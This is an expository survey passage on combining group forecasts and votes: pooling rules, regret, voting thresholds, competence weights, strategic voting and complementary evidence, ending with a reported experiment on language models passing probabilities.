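Knowing the prior helps less than one might expect. The product rule with the true prior has a regret of 0.0403, which is worse than the log-odds rule without any prior. Chen and colleagues reduce the regret to 0.0228 by multiplying each report's log odds by 0.656 and subtracting about half the prior log odds. When one member is better informed, however, the problem is no harder if the chances are unknown. The right answer is still that member's report, and the precision-weighted rule still has a regret of 0.0225.

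### Why more members may not help

Arieli and colleagues proved that enlarging the group does not solve these problems. As the number of conditionally independent members grows, the regret of every rule approaches 1/4, which is the regret of ignoring the reports and always answering 1/2.

Their explanation starts with a large group in which everyone reports either 1/4 or 3/4. Suppose 75 per cent of the members report 3/4. If the prior was 1/2, the claim is almost certainly true, since a true claim would lead 75 per cent to report 3/4 and a false one only 25 per cent. If the prior was 0.7, the claim is almost certainly false, since a false claim would lead 75 per cent to report 3/4 and a true one 96 per cent. Adding members establishes the figure of 75 per cent more exactly but doesn't show which prior is correct, so anyone who doesn't know the prior may have no better answer than 1/2.

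With only these two priors, the combiner would still recognize the truth after seeing a share of 25 or 96 per cent. The adversary can make 96 per cent ambiguous too by adding a third prior under which that share indicates a false claim, and can keep adding priors in the same way. To make this chain long enough, the adversary has to use reports very close to 1/2.

The theorem shows that the regret with n members is at least 1/4 − 3√(log n / n). With natural logarithms, this bound is almost zero for a thousand members and 0.16 for ten thousand, so it matters for very large crowds but not for committees. The regret is measured against the omniscient expert, who benefits from every new member. The combiner can always do as well as a typical member by copying one, but without a known prior, there is no guarantee that having more members will help.

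### Guaranteeing a share of the improvement

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, measure rules differently. They ask what share of the possible improvement over the prior a rule achieves:

share = (loss of the prior − loss of the rule) / (loss of the prior − loss of the pooled evidence)

For the three inspectors, the linear average achieves about 66 per cent. Neyman and Roughgarden looked for the share that a rule can guarantee with any number of members, whether the members forecast probabilities or quantities such as economic growth.

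They assume that the members' evidence consists of substitutes, meaning that each piece is worth less the more one already knows. In that case, picking one of k members at random achieves at least 1/k of the improvement on average. Surprisingly, this assumption alone allows no better guarantee, so they add a stronger one, projective substitutes. Take any two sets of members, A and B, and let A predict what B would conclude from its evidence. If both sets then learn what one more member knows, A's prediction must not become less accurate. The guaranteed shares are then as follows:

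| Members | Random member | Linear average | Upper limit for any rule without the prior | Average extremized from a known prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0% | 70.6% | 70.6% | 76.0% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 52.0% | 55.6% | 59.6% |
| 5 | 20.0% | 33.6% | 36.0% | 41.2% |
| 7 | 14.3% | 24.8% | 26.5% | 31.4% |

Averaging has its guarantee because it cancels much of the error when the members' reports differ a lot, and because under projective substitutes, reports that are close together must each already be fairly accurate.

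Without the prior, no rule can do much better. Suppose each of k members sees one number drawn from a normal distribution, and the group has to forecast the sum of all the numbers. Each member reports their own number plus the distribution's mean for each of the other k − 1 numbers. A combiner who knew the mean could recover the sum exactly, but without it the combiner can do no better than the average report, which achieves a share of 2/k − 1/k².

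If the combiner knows the prior, extremizing the average raises the guarantee. The best factor depends on the number of members and approaches √3, or about 1.73, in large groups. In an example from Neyman and Roughgarden, growth has averaged 3 per cent a year, and three models predict 3.5, 1.5 and −1 per cent. Their average is 1.3, and multiplying its distance from 3 by 1.73 would lower it to 0.1. But the factor should be 1 when all members saw the same evidence and much larger when their evidence is separate, so no fixed factor can guarantee a share above 4k/(k + 1)² for k members, which is 44 per cent for seven.

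Guo and colleagues criticize judging rules by ratios. They computed the best rule under three criteria: the difference between the rule's loss and the omniscient expert's, the ratio of the two losses, and the rule's loss alone. With the ratio, the adversary concentrated on cases where the omniscient expert is almost certain, because dividing by a loss near zero makes the ratio large even when the rule's error is small. With the loss alone, it concentrated on cases where nobody has any evidence. Only the difference produced a rule that did well across the whole range.

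This criticism doesn't apply directly to Neyman and Roughgarden, who use a ratio of improvements, not of losses. But their measure doesn't show how much accuracy is lost. A rule that achieves half of a possible improvement of 0.002 falls short by 0.001, and one that achieves half of a possible improvement of 0.2 falls short by 0.1, but both have a share of one half. Regret is the better guide if the group cares most about how much accuracy it could lose. The share is more informative when the evidence is weak, since every rule then has a small regret, even one that ignores the reports.

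### Asking what others will report

The combiner can also ask members what they expect others to report on average. In the earlier example, two inspectors share one test and each run one more. When both report 0.467, the combiner can't tell whether the shared test flagged the part. But an inspector who saw a flag on the shared test expects the other to report about 0.58 on average, while one who saw a clean result expects about 0.23. The combiner can therefore infer the shared result from either inspector's answer, which eliminates the reporting loss.

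*Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which asking one member to predict another's report lets the group find the right answer. The group forecasts a sum of independent numbers, each with an average of zero. Every member sees one shared number and one private number, and reports their total. Suppose the shared number is 4 and three members' private numbers are 1, −2 and 3. They report 5, 2 and 7, and the right answer is 4 + 1 − 2 + 3 = 6. No way of combining such reports alone can guarantee an improvement over the prior estimate of zero that lasts as the group grows. But if we ask the first member to predict the second member's report, the prediction is 4, because the first member knows the shared number and expects the second's private number to be zero. Subtracting 4 from each report gives the private numbers, and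 adding them to 4 gives 6.

More complicated overlaps need more questions. Frongillo and colleagues allow every possible subset of the members to share a piece of evidence that nobody else has. They prove that n well-chosen questions can recover the right answer for n members, and that d questions can guarantee a fraction d/n of the possible improvement. Some of these questions are hard to answer, such as what one member expects a second to expect of a third. If each question may involve at most d members and d nested expectations, the guaranteed fraction comes close to 1 only when d is well above the square root of n.

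The members can be paid to answer honestly. A member who forecasts the outcome is paid less as the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome grows. A member who predicts a colleague's report is paid by the same rule, with that report in place of the outcome, and the colleague also has reason to report honestly. The combiner doesn't need to know the prior, but the members do, and the method relies on the evidence adding up in this simple way.

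*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a simpler method for yes/no questions in large groups. Each member votes for an answer and predicts how the others will vote. The group chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than the members predicted on average.

This resolves the ambiguity in the large group where 75 per cent report 3/4. Suppose members vote "yes" if they report 3/4 and "no" if they report 1/4. If the prior was 1/2, a member who reports 3/4 expects 62.5 per cent to vote "yes", and one who reports 1/4 expects 37.5 per cent. The average prediction across all members is 56 per cent. The actual vote is higher, at 75 per cent, so "yes" is surprisingly popular, and the claim is indeed true. If the prior was 0.7, the two predictions are 91 and 80 per cent, and the average across members is 88. The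 actual 75 per cent is lower than that, so "no" is surprisingly popular, and the claim is indeed false.

Suppose a larger share of members votes "yes" if the claim is true than if it is false. A member who is unsure whether it is true predicts a share between these two. The actual share is therefore above every prediction if the claim is true and below every prediction if it is false.

The argument fails if anything besides the truth affects the votes in a way that members don't foresee. If the prior is 1/2 and the claim is false, for example, a rumour could raise the "yes" vote from 25 to 75 per cent. The wrong answer would then be surprisingly popular if members didn't realize how widely the rumour had spread. The method also depends on good predictions. If members in the second case guessed that only 70 per cent would vote "yes", the group would accept a false claim. In a small group,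 chance alone can push the vote to the wrong side of the prediction.

In *Extracting the wisdom of crowds when information is shared*, Palley and Soll (2019) use members' predictions to correct an average estimate of a quantity. Suppose a large group estimates how often a new machine fails. Everyone has read the same trial, in which 20 per cent of the machines failed. Each member has also tested a separate sample of the same size and gives it the same weight as the trial. If the true rate is 30 per cent, the private samples average about 30 per cent, so the members' estimates average about 25. This is too low because the trial gets half the weight, although it is only one sample among many.

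When members predict the others' average estimate, they know that the others have read the trial, and they expect the others' samples to match their own estimates. Each prediction is therefore halfway between 20 and the member's own estimate, and the predictions average 22.5. The gap between 25 and 22.5 shows which way the shared trial is pulling the group. Pivoting moves the average away from the predictions. Its simplest form moves it by the size of the gap:

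pivoted estimate = average estimate + (average estimate − average prediction)

This gives 27.5. A combiner who knows that members give their private samples a weight w can divide the gap by w, which here gives 25 + 2.5/0.5 = 30.

The simple form gives the shared trial a quarter of the weight in this example. That is correct for three members, who have four equally large samples between them. With two members the trial should get a third of the weight, so the simple form adjusts too much. With ten it should get only an eleventh, so the simple form adjusts too little. Pivoting can also move the estimate the wrong way if the predictions reflect something other than shared evidence. If members believed that their colleagues exaggerate failure rates and so predicted an average of 28, the pivoted estimate would be 22, further from the truth than the average they started with.

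## Deciding by votes or by probabilities

When a factory manager has to scrap a part or pass it, an error in the group's probability matters only if it leads to the wrong choice. If the evidence supports a probability of 0.95 and the group says 0.90, the manager will usually make the same choice. Letting each inspector vote can therefore compete with the pooling rules, even though it is a much cruder method.

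### From a probability to a threshold

Suppose that scrapping a sound part costs a and passing a faulty one costs b, each compared with making the right choice. If the part is faulty with probability p, scrapping it has an expected cost of (1 − p)a, and passing it has an expected cost of pb. Scrapping is better when

p / (1 − p) > a / b, or equivalently p > a / (a + b)

If the two errors cost the same, the threshold is 0.5. If passing a faulty part costs four times as much as scrapping a sound one, the threshold falls to 0.2.

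Ben-Yashar and Danziger (2014), in *When Is Voting Optimal?*, combine this threshold with the product rule. They divide each member's reported odds by the prior odds, multiply the results and compare the product with a critical value:

critical value = (a / b) / prior odds

In the inspectors' example, errors are equally costly, so the critical value is 1/(3/7), or about 2.33. Two flags and a clean result give a product of 7.1, so the manager should scrap the part. One flag and two clean results give 1.19, so the manager should pass it. If the members are calibrated and their evidence is conditionally independent, comparing the product with the critical value always leads to the same decision as comparing the pooled-evidence probability with the threshold, so no other rule has a lower expected cost.

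### When votes are as good as probabilities

Suppose each inspector votes to scrap a part if their test flags it and to pass it otherwise. The pooled-evidence probability is 0.754 after two flags and 0.338 after one, so with a threshold of 1/2 the majority vote always matches the choice that the full evidence supports. The vote is still wrong for 18.9 per cent of parts because the tests are imperfect.

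The manager does much worse by scrapping parts only when the average report exceeds 1/2. This rule passes the 15 per cent of parts with exactly two flags and raises the error rate to 26.5 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for a single inspector. A threshold of 0.4 would give the same decisions as the majority vote every time.

Voting loses no information here because each inspector has only two possible reports, so the group can infer the report from the vote. Ben-Yashar and Danziger prove that a weighted supermajority rule can reproduce the optimal decision in every situation if and only if each member's report can take at most two values. Under such a rule, each member's votes for and against a proposal have their own weights, and the group accepts the proposal if the weighted votes for it exceed those against it by some fixed amount.

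If there are only two values, the group can weight each vote by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio it reveals. The weighted total is then the logarithm of the product of these ratios, and the group compares this total with the logarithm of the critical value.

Weighted votes can lead to the wrong choice when one person has three possible reports. Suppose the prior is 1/2 and both errors are equally bad. Ann's evidence leads her to report 1/3 or 2/3, and Ben's leads him to report 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. Ben has only two possible votes, so he must vote the same way after two of his reports. Suppose he votes "yes" after both 0.5 and 0.8. Ann reports 1/3 and votes "no". If Ben's report is 0.8, the combined odds are 1/2 × 4 = 2 and the group should choose "yes". If it is 0.5, the combined odds are 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 and the group should choose "no". The votes are the same in both cases, so no choice of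 weights can get both right. Grouping Ben's reports differently causes the same problem in other cases.

The theorem concerns rules that must work in every situation. In a particular case, voting may be optimal even when many reports are possible. For example, someone who decides alone can always turn a probability into the right "yes" or "no".

Simpler voting rules are optimal only under stricter conditions. Ben-Yashar and Danziger call a situation symmetric if the prior is 1/2 and the two errors are equally bad. A weighted majority rule gives each member one weight, whichever way that member votes, and chooses the side with the greater total. In a symmetric situation, a weighted majority rule is optimal if and only if each member's two possible reports sum to one, such as 0.3 and 0.7. A simple majority is optimal only if all the members also have the same two possible reports.

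The inspectors' situation isn't symmetric, since their prior is 0.3 and each reports either 0.2 or 0.6. Their votes should count equally because the inspectors are interchangeable, but the number of votes needed to scrap a part depends on the costs, which set the probability threshold for scrapping. One vote is enough if the threshold is between 0.078 and 0.338, and all three are needed if it is between 0.754 and 0.948. Majority rule is right only for thresholds between 0.338 and 0.754.

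The right number of votes also depends on the size of the group. With five inspectors and a threshold of 1/2, two flags give a probability of 0.51 that the part is faulty, so two votes should be enough. With a hundred inspectors, 31 votes should be enough, and requiring 31 separates faulty parts from sound ones almost perfectly. Requiring a simple majority of the hundred would let more than half of all faulty parts pass.

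### What a vote hides

Ben-Yashar and Danziger object to voting mainly because a member casts the same vote when 51 per cent sure as when 99 per cent sure. In their example, each member makes three independent observations. Suppose the prior is 1/2 and each observation is right two thirds of the time. A member whose observations all favour the claim would report a probability of 8/9, and one with two in favour and one against would report 2/3, but both would vote "yes".

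On their own, these members choose correctly 74.1 per cent of the time. Two members who vote, and toss a coin if they disagree, do no better. If they combine their probabilities, they choose correctly 79.0 per cent of the time, because when they disagree they follow the stronger evidence. For example, reports of 8/9 and 1/3 combine into 0.8. The advantage is smaller in larger groups. Six members who combine their probabilities are right 92.5 per cent of the time, and seven who vote are right 92.1 per cent of the time, so here a group that combines probabilities needs about one member fewer to be as accurate as a group that votes.

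Allowing abstentions recovers some of the lost information. A member who makes two observations has three possible reports, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and can abstain at 0.5, when the observations conflict. Ben-Yashar and Danziger prove that a weighted supermajority rule with abstentions can always match the optimal decision if and only if each member has at most three possible reports. Adding options such as "strongly for" and "weakly for" accommodates more possible reports. With enough options, voting becomes the same as reporting a probability.

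Voting can also protect the group because it hides how sure members are. Suppose the prior is 1/2 and three members' evidence supports 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, which the product rule combines into 0.2. If the first member is overconfident and reports 0.99, the product rule gives 0.91, but a majority still votes against the claim. A group that has never checked its members' calibration may reasonably give up a few percentage points of accuracy to limit the damage one exaggerated report can do.

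### Weighting votes by competence

A group that knows how often each member is right can give better members more weight. Suppose the situation is symmetric, the members' votes are conditionally independent, and member i votes correctly with probability pᵢ whichever option is right. A vote for an option then has a likelihood ratio of pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ), and a vote against it has the inverse. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum in which each vote counts for or against the option with weight

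wᵢ = ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, showed that a vote with these weights is right as often as possible. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, give a short proof. Whenever the members disagree, either the "yes" voters are all right and the "no" voters are all wrong, or the reverse. The weighted vote always chooses the more probable of these two possibilities, so it makes the fewest errors.

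Shapley and Grofman describe a group in which two members are right 90 per cent of the time and three are right 60 per cent of the time. A simple majority is right 87.7 per cent of the time, so the group would do better to follow one of its two better members. The optimal voting weights are 2.20 for each of the better members and 0.41 for each of the others, so the better two decide if they agree, and the other three break the tie if they don't. This raises the group's accuracy to 92.7 per cent.

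A member's weight depends only on that member's own competence, but the member's influence also depends on the others. If three members are right 55, 60 and 70 per cent of the time, their weights are 0.20, 0.41 and 0.85. The third member always decides, because 0.85 is more than the other two weights combined. If the first member improves to 65 per cent, that member's weight rises to 0.62, and the first two together can outvote the third. The best rule is then a simple majority, which is right 71.9 per cent of the time.

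*General representation of epistemically optimal procedures* (Dietrich, 2006) extends the result to anything members might submit, including votes, probabilities and statements such as "I am rather sure of guilt". Dietrich starts from a weak requirement called epistemic monotonicity, under which a group that would choose an option after one set of submissions must also choose it after any set that makes the option at least as likely to be correct. When submissions are conditionally independent, the rules that meet this requirement are exactly those that add up the submissions' log likelihood ratios and compare the total with some threshold. The prior and how bad each kind of error would be affect only the choice of threshold.

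Dietrich's result also covers members who are better at recognizing one option than the other. An inspector's vote to scrap has a weight of 1.25, but a vote to pass has only 0.54 because the test misses half of all faulty parts, so 31 votes to scrap can outweigh 69 to pass.

Calibrated probabilities need no competence weights, since each report already shows how strong the member's evidence is. The group can add up the reported log odds and compare the total with

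ln(a / b) + (n − 1) × prior log odds

where n is the number of members. Dietrich also allows some members to report probabilities while others vote. Suppose the situation is symmetric and an expert reports 0.8, while three people who are right 60 per cent of the time vote the other way. The expert's log odds are 1.39 and the voters' weights sum to 1.22, so the expert prevails. If the expert had reported 0.75, with log odds of 1.10, the others would have won.

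### When competence is unknown

A group usually has to estimate its members' competence from past decisions. Berend and Kontorovich show that no rule based on such records is best for every combination of true competences. Using each member's past success rate in the formula works well when records are long, but a member who has been right three times out of three would get an infinite weight. For short records, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a safer weight, the success rate minus 1/2. This weight can't exceed 1/2, but that limit also prevents the group from relying heavily on one outstanding expert.

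They also describe a Bayesian solution that starts with a probability distribution over each member's possible competence. If all values are equally likely at first, a member who has been right three times out of three has odds of 4 to 1 of being right next time, which gives a weight of 1.39. After 30 correct answers out of 30, the odds are 31 to 1 and the weight is 3.43. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) concludes that weights can make up for almost any pattern of incompetence in a large electorate, even if they track competence with random errors.

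Without any records, the natural choice is to count votes equally. By Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, if voters are independent and each is right with the same probability above 1/2, the majority in an odd-numbered group becomes more accurate as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches 100 per cent. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time with three voters and about 98 per cent with 101.

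### When votes are correlated

Even slight correlation between votes can undo this improvement. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) analyses a model in which each voter copies an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise votes independently. If the leader is as competent as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is π².

Suppose the leader and the voters are each right 60 per cent of the time. When the leader is wrong, a voter is right only if they don't copy the leader and then judge correctly, which has probability (1 − π) × 0.6. The majority vote of a large group can correct the leader's mistake only if this probability exceeds 1/2, so π must be below 1/6. Karge's general limit gives the same figure, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.028. Above that limit, a very large group is right almost exactly when its leader is right, so it is also right about 60 per cent of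 the time.

Competence weights can produce wrong decisions for the same reason. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) describes a group that weights its members' votes as if they were independent, although some members always vote alike. Eleven such members can be enough to wrongly outvote a more competent person. The remedy is to give them the weight of a single vote between them. Shapley and Grofman suggest a similar method for partly correlated votes. The group divides its members into blocs that are roughly independent of one another, finds the best rule within each bloc, and then weights the blocs by their competence.

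In unusual cases, a unanimous vote can be evidence against the chosen option. Shapley and Grofman imagine three voters, one of whom is certain to be wrong, though nobody knows which. The other two are each right 90 per cent of the time, independently of each other. If all three agree, they must all be wrong. The majority is right 81 per cent of the time, but a rule that follows the majority in split votes and reverses unanimous ones is right 82 per cent of the time. No weighted majority rule can do this, because under such a rule an extra vote for an option never counts against it.

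### When honest voting is a mistake

All of these rules depend on members voting or reporting honestly. If the members want the same outcome and the group uses the optimal rule, honesty is a Nash equilibrium: no member can improve the expected outcome by acting differently while the others stay honest. *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich 2002) gives a simple proof for votes. If a member could improve the group's decisions by sometimes voting against his or her own evidence, the group could build the same change into its rule and get better decisions from honest votes, so the original rule could not have been optimal. The same argument applies to reported probabilities and to several members acting together.

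*Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 1996) showed that honest voting under other rules can be a mistake even when everybody has the same goal. A vote matters only if it changes the result, so a rational member should consider what the others must have observed for that to happen.

Suppose the manager scraps a part only if all three inspectors vote to scrap it, although the two errors are equally bad. An inspector with a clean result knows that their own vote matters only if the other two have voted to scrap. If those two voted honestly, both have flags, and the probability that the part is faulty is 0.754. The inspector should therefore vote to scrap despite the clean result. The table shows how different ways of voting perform.

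| How the inspectors vote | Share of sound parts scrapped | Share of faulty parts passed | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity rule, all honest | 0.3% | 87.5% | 26.5% |
| Unanimity rule, one always votes to scrap | 2.0% | 75.0% | 23.9% |
| Unanimity rule, all sometimes ignore clean results | 2.5% | 79.6% | 25.7% |
| Unanimity rule, all always vote to scrap | 100% | 0% | 70.0% |
| Majority rule, all honest | 5.5% | 50.0% | 18.9% |

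One dishonest inspector helps the group, but if all three reason the same way and always vote to scrap, the manager scraps every part. The second row is an equilibrium, but the inspectors have to agree on who will ignore the test. The third row is the equilibrium in which all three behave alike. Each votes to scrap after 18 per cent of clean results, which makes an inspector with a clean result indifferent between the two votes. Under majority rule, a vote matters only if the other two disagree. A flag then raises the probability to 0.754 and a clean result lowers it to 0.338, so every inspector should vote honestly.

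The equilibria in the second and third rows are both better than honest voting under the unanimity rule. McLennan (1998), in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, explains why members with a common goal can expect at least one such equilibrium. The combination of voting strategies with the best expected outcome must be an equilibrium, since nobody can improve on it. But a better rule helps more than strategic voting does.

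Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, applied this reasoning to juries. They showed that when jurors vote strategically, a unanimity rule meant to protect innocent defendants can make both kinds of error likely, and that a larger jury may even convict more innocent people. The same effect appears with the inspectors. If twelve of them vote under the unanimity rule and all behave alike, each votes to scrap after 72 per cent of clean results. The manager then scraps 3.5 per cent of sound parts and passes 84 per cent of faulty ones, compared with 2.5 per cent and 80 per cent with three inspectors.

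The result for juries depends partly on the model. Duggan and Martinelli (1998) modeled jurors who see evidence of any strength instead of just two kinds, and found a condition under which unanimity is biased towards convicting the innocent. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) found that honest voting can be an equilibrium under unanimity if the model allows mistrials or some communication among jurors.

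Majority rule has the same problem when it is the wrong rule. With 101 inspectors, one vote matters only if the other hundred are evenly split. In that case, fifty inspectors have flagged the part, which is almost conclusive evidence that it is faulty, so an inspector with a clean result should ignore that result. Austen-Smith and Banks showed that, for equally competent members, honest voting is rational exactly when the rule is optimal.

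Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich found that this doesn't hold for members of unequal competence if their votes must count equally. In one of their examples, one member is always right and another almost always is. When they disagree, the group chooses the option that was slightly more likely beforehand, which is the best tie-breaking rule if both vote honestly. But the less competent member can do better by always voting for the less likely option, because then the other member's vote always decides. Optimal weights remove this incentive by letting the perfect member's vote alone decide.

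Laslier and Weibull (2006), in *Commitee decisions*, suggest making majority rule slightly random. If a randomly drawn vote decides the outcome, members should follow their own evidence, because the draw reveals nothing about what the others observed. They prove that the slightly random rule makes honest voting the only equilibrium, and that the chance of a wrong decision still approaches zero as the group grows. In a large enough committee, even a slight dislike of voting against one's beliefs has the same effect, because a single vote is very unlikely to change the outcome.

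### When members want different outcomes

Members can disagree about the costs of errors and still have no reason to mislead one another. Three inspectors with thresholds of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 would all scrap a part with two flags and pass a part with one. Laslier and Weibull also find that honest voting is an equilibrium under the best equal-vote rule if members' priors and costs are similar enough.

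Suppose that one inspector cares much more about faulty parts and would scrap any part whose probability of being faulty is above 0.2, while the manager uses a threshold of 1/2. This inspector wants to scrap every part with at least one flag. If the group applies the product rule to the inspectors' probabilities and the others report honestly, this inspector can always get the desired decision by exaggerating. After a flag, reporting 0.75 instead of 0.6 raises the group's probability to 0.505, just above the manager's threshold, even when both colleagues have clean results. After a clean result, reporting 0.6 instead of 0.2 is enough to have the part scrapped if either colleague has a flag.

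Under majority rule, the same inspector would always vote to scrap, and the manager would scrap any part that either colleague flagged. But the inspector could no longer get a part scrapped when both colleagues got clean results. A manager who suspects that the inspectors have different goals therefore has a reason to ask for votes, even though honest probabilities would never lead to a worse decision than votes.

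## Evidence that only matters in combination

Ruth and Sam each toss a fair coin in private, and a third person wants to know whether the coins landed the same way up. Ruth sees heads. Sam's coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, so Ruth reports a probability of 1/2 that the coins match. She would also report 1/2 if she saw tails, and Sam would report 1/2 in either case. But if they told each other what they saw, they would know whether the coins match.

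| Ruth's coin | Sam's coin | Reports | Pooled-evidence probability of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 |
| Heads | Tails | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0 |
| Tails | Heads | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0 |
| Tails | Tails | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 |

Neyman and Roughgarden call this the XOR information structure, after the logical operation "one or the other but not both". The reports are the same in all four cases, so any pooling rule has to give the same answer each time. The best constant answer is 1/2, which has an expected squared loss of 0.25, while a forecast based on the pooled evidence has a loss of zero. Because of examples like this, no rule can guarantee a regret below 1/4 when the evidence is unrestricted. Frongillo and colleagues ask members to predict each other's reports to account for shared evidence, but that doesn't help here, since Ruth is certain that Sam will report 1/2. Exchanging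 probabilities doesn't help either, because the two already agree.

The product rule fails here because the coins are not conditionally independent. They are independent at first, but once we know that they match, we can infer either coin from the other.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* calls such evidence informational complements, the opposite of substitutes. The coins are useful only together. Evidence can also be complementary in a milder way. Suppose a contract is valid only if both signatures are genuine, each is genuine with probability 1/2 independently of the other, and two experts check one signature each. With no checks, the expected squared loss is 0.1875. The first check lowers it by 0.0625, and the second lowers it by a further 0.125, twice as much.

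A listener can still work out from the reports what each expert found. An expert who finds a genuine signature reports 1/2 and one who finds a forgery reports 0, so two reports of 1/2 mean that the contract is valid. The product rule would give only 0.75, but this is combination loss, because the reports contain enough information to reach the right answer. Reporting loss occurs when different observations lead to the same report. If both coins landed heads 51 per cent of the time, Ruth and Sam would report 0.51 after heads and 0.49 after tails, and a listener who knew about the bias could work out both results. If they rounded to the nearest ten per cent, they would always report 0.5, and the listener would again learn nothing.

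### Measuring the reporting loss

Chu and Shen define the reporting loss under log loss as

reporting loss = H(Y|S,P\*) − H(Y|S,U) = I(Y;U|S,P\*)

The outcome Y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. S is the information all the members share, including the prior. U is all their private evidence, and P\* is the list of probabilities they would report if each updated without error. H(Y|S,P\*), a conditional entropy, is the expected log loss of the best possible forecast from S and P\*. H(Y|S,U) is the expected log loss of the best possible forecast from S and U. I(Y;U|S,P\*), a conditional mutual information, is how much learning U would lower the expected log loss of the best forecast for someone who already knows S and P\*.

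The two expressions are equal because S and U determine P\*. Once S and U are known, P\* adds no information about Y, so H(Y|S,U) equals H(Y|S,U,P\*). The difference is therefore the information about Y that U adds beyond S and P\*.

For the two coins, the best forecast from the reports is always 1/2, which has a log loss of log 2, or about 0.693. The combined evidence determines the answer, so a forecast based on it has zero log loss, and the reporting loss is log 2. This is the largest reporting loss possible for a yes/no question, because always forecasting 1/2 has a log loss of log 2.

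If the evidence is conditionally independent, the two entropies are equal and the reporting loss is zero, because the product rule uses only S and P\*. The two inspectors who share one test and each run another are an intermediate case, with a reporting loss of 0.012.

### When language models pass on probabilities

Chu and Shen tested these limits on teams of AI language models, using Qwen3.5 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters and a small Gemma model from Google. In one arrangement, each model reported a probability and a program combined the reports. In the other, a program forwarded the private facts to a model that made the final forecast.

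In the monitoring task, three models each saw one sensor reading from a machine that was equally likely to be faulty or sound, and all three saw the result of a shared inspection. Each sensor was right 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others given the machine's state. The theoretical reporting loss is zero, and both Qwen models achieved it. Applying the product rule to their reports gave the exact answer for all 32 combinations of readings, with an expected log loss of 0.440, the same as from forwarding the readings. Averaging the probabilities gave a loss of 0.514, and adding the log odds without correcting for the shared inspection gave 0.560.

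The compatibility task resembles the coin example. One model was told what a customer had ordered, and another was told what the warehouse had sent. The delivery was compatible if the connector matched and the capacity and temperature ratings were high enough. Applying the product rule to the reports gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, for all three models. Forwarding the facts gave the right answer in all 60.

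The Qwen models' reports were exact, so better estimates would not have helped them, and neither would a better rule. Of the 64 possible combinations of order and product, 46 are incompatible. If we group the combinations by the two exact reports they produce, no group has a majority of compatible ones. No rule can therefore get more than 46 right, which is also the score for always answering "no". The reports do lower the log loss, because they show that some combinations are almost certainly incompatible, but they never justify a confident "yes".

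In the third task, Chu and Shen varied the reporting loss. Two models each received a noisy sensor reading and one digit, 0 or 1, of a two-digit code. Whether the digits matched gave further evidence about the machine's state, but neither digit was informative alone. The table shows five settings in which the sensors were right 70 per cent of the time. The measured penalty is the extra log loss from pooling the larger Qwen model's reports instead of giving it all the facts.

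| Chance that the code clue is wrong | Theoretical reporting loss | Measured penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 30% | 0.060 | 0.057 |
| 10% | 0.275 | 0.290 |
| 2% | 0.457 | 0.457 |
| 0% | 0.541 | 0.541 |

In all nine settings, the measured penalty was within 0.020 of the theoretical reporting loss. In three of them, the full evidence left the same uncertainty, a log loss of 0.300, but the theoretical reporting losses were 0.074, 0.306 and 0.393. The measured penalties were 0.069, 0.325 and 0.393, so they varied with the information missing from the reports, not with the difficulty of the question.

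The smaller Qwen model's results fit the theory much less well. It made mistakes in its reports, and it gave invalid answers in 19 of 288 cases when it had all the facts. With the penalties for those answers included, pooling its reports did better than giving it all the facts in six of the nine settings. Sharing evidence removes the reporting loss only if somebody can use the evidence correctly. The tasks were also artificial, and the models knew how the evidence arose, which few real groups do.

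### Asking before answering

Complementary evidence can be too long to forward in full. In Chu and Shen's lookup task, one model knew an error code and another held a manual of 16 or 64 entries that stated whether each error required a repair. Neither the code nor the manual alone shows whether a repair is required, so both models should report a probability of 1/2. Pooling their probabilities gave the right answer in 52 of 100 cases.

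Messages could contain at most 64 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When the holder of the manual had to write without knowing the code, it could fit only seven entries, which included the right one in 29 of the 100 cases. The final reader had to guess in the others, and got 74 right overall. When the model with the code sent it first, the other could reply with the one entry that mattered, and both Qwen models were right in all 100 cases. When everyone already knew the code, both methods scored 100.

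The theory of communication complexity explains the advantage of asking first. A single message that can answer any question about the manual must grow in proportion to the number of entries. If the question comes first, a manual with 64 entries requires only six bits for the question and one for the answer.

Asking first is unnecessary if the whole manual fits into one message. When Chu and Shen wrote the manual in a compact code, the larger Qwen model was right in all 50 cases, with or without asking. With 1,024 entries and a higher message limit, the compact manual still fitted, but without asking, the model read it correctly in only 22 of 25 cases. It got all 25 right when it asked first, or when it had more room to reason from the compact manual.

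Asking questions first took the larger Qwen model about 2.6 times as much computation as sending a single message. It did not help Gemma, which left out the code in 32 of 50 exchanges and scored 35 when it was meant to ask first, compared with 37 when it wasn't.

### Reports that contain the evidence

Every pooling rule fails in the coin example only because Ruth and Sam each report a single number, the probability that the coins match. They could instead report a probability for each of the four ways the coins might have landed. Baccelli and Stewart (2020), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, prove that if members report probabilities over states detailed enough to include their evidence, geometric pooling recovers the pooled-evidence probability exactly.

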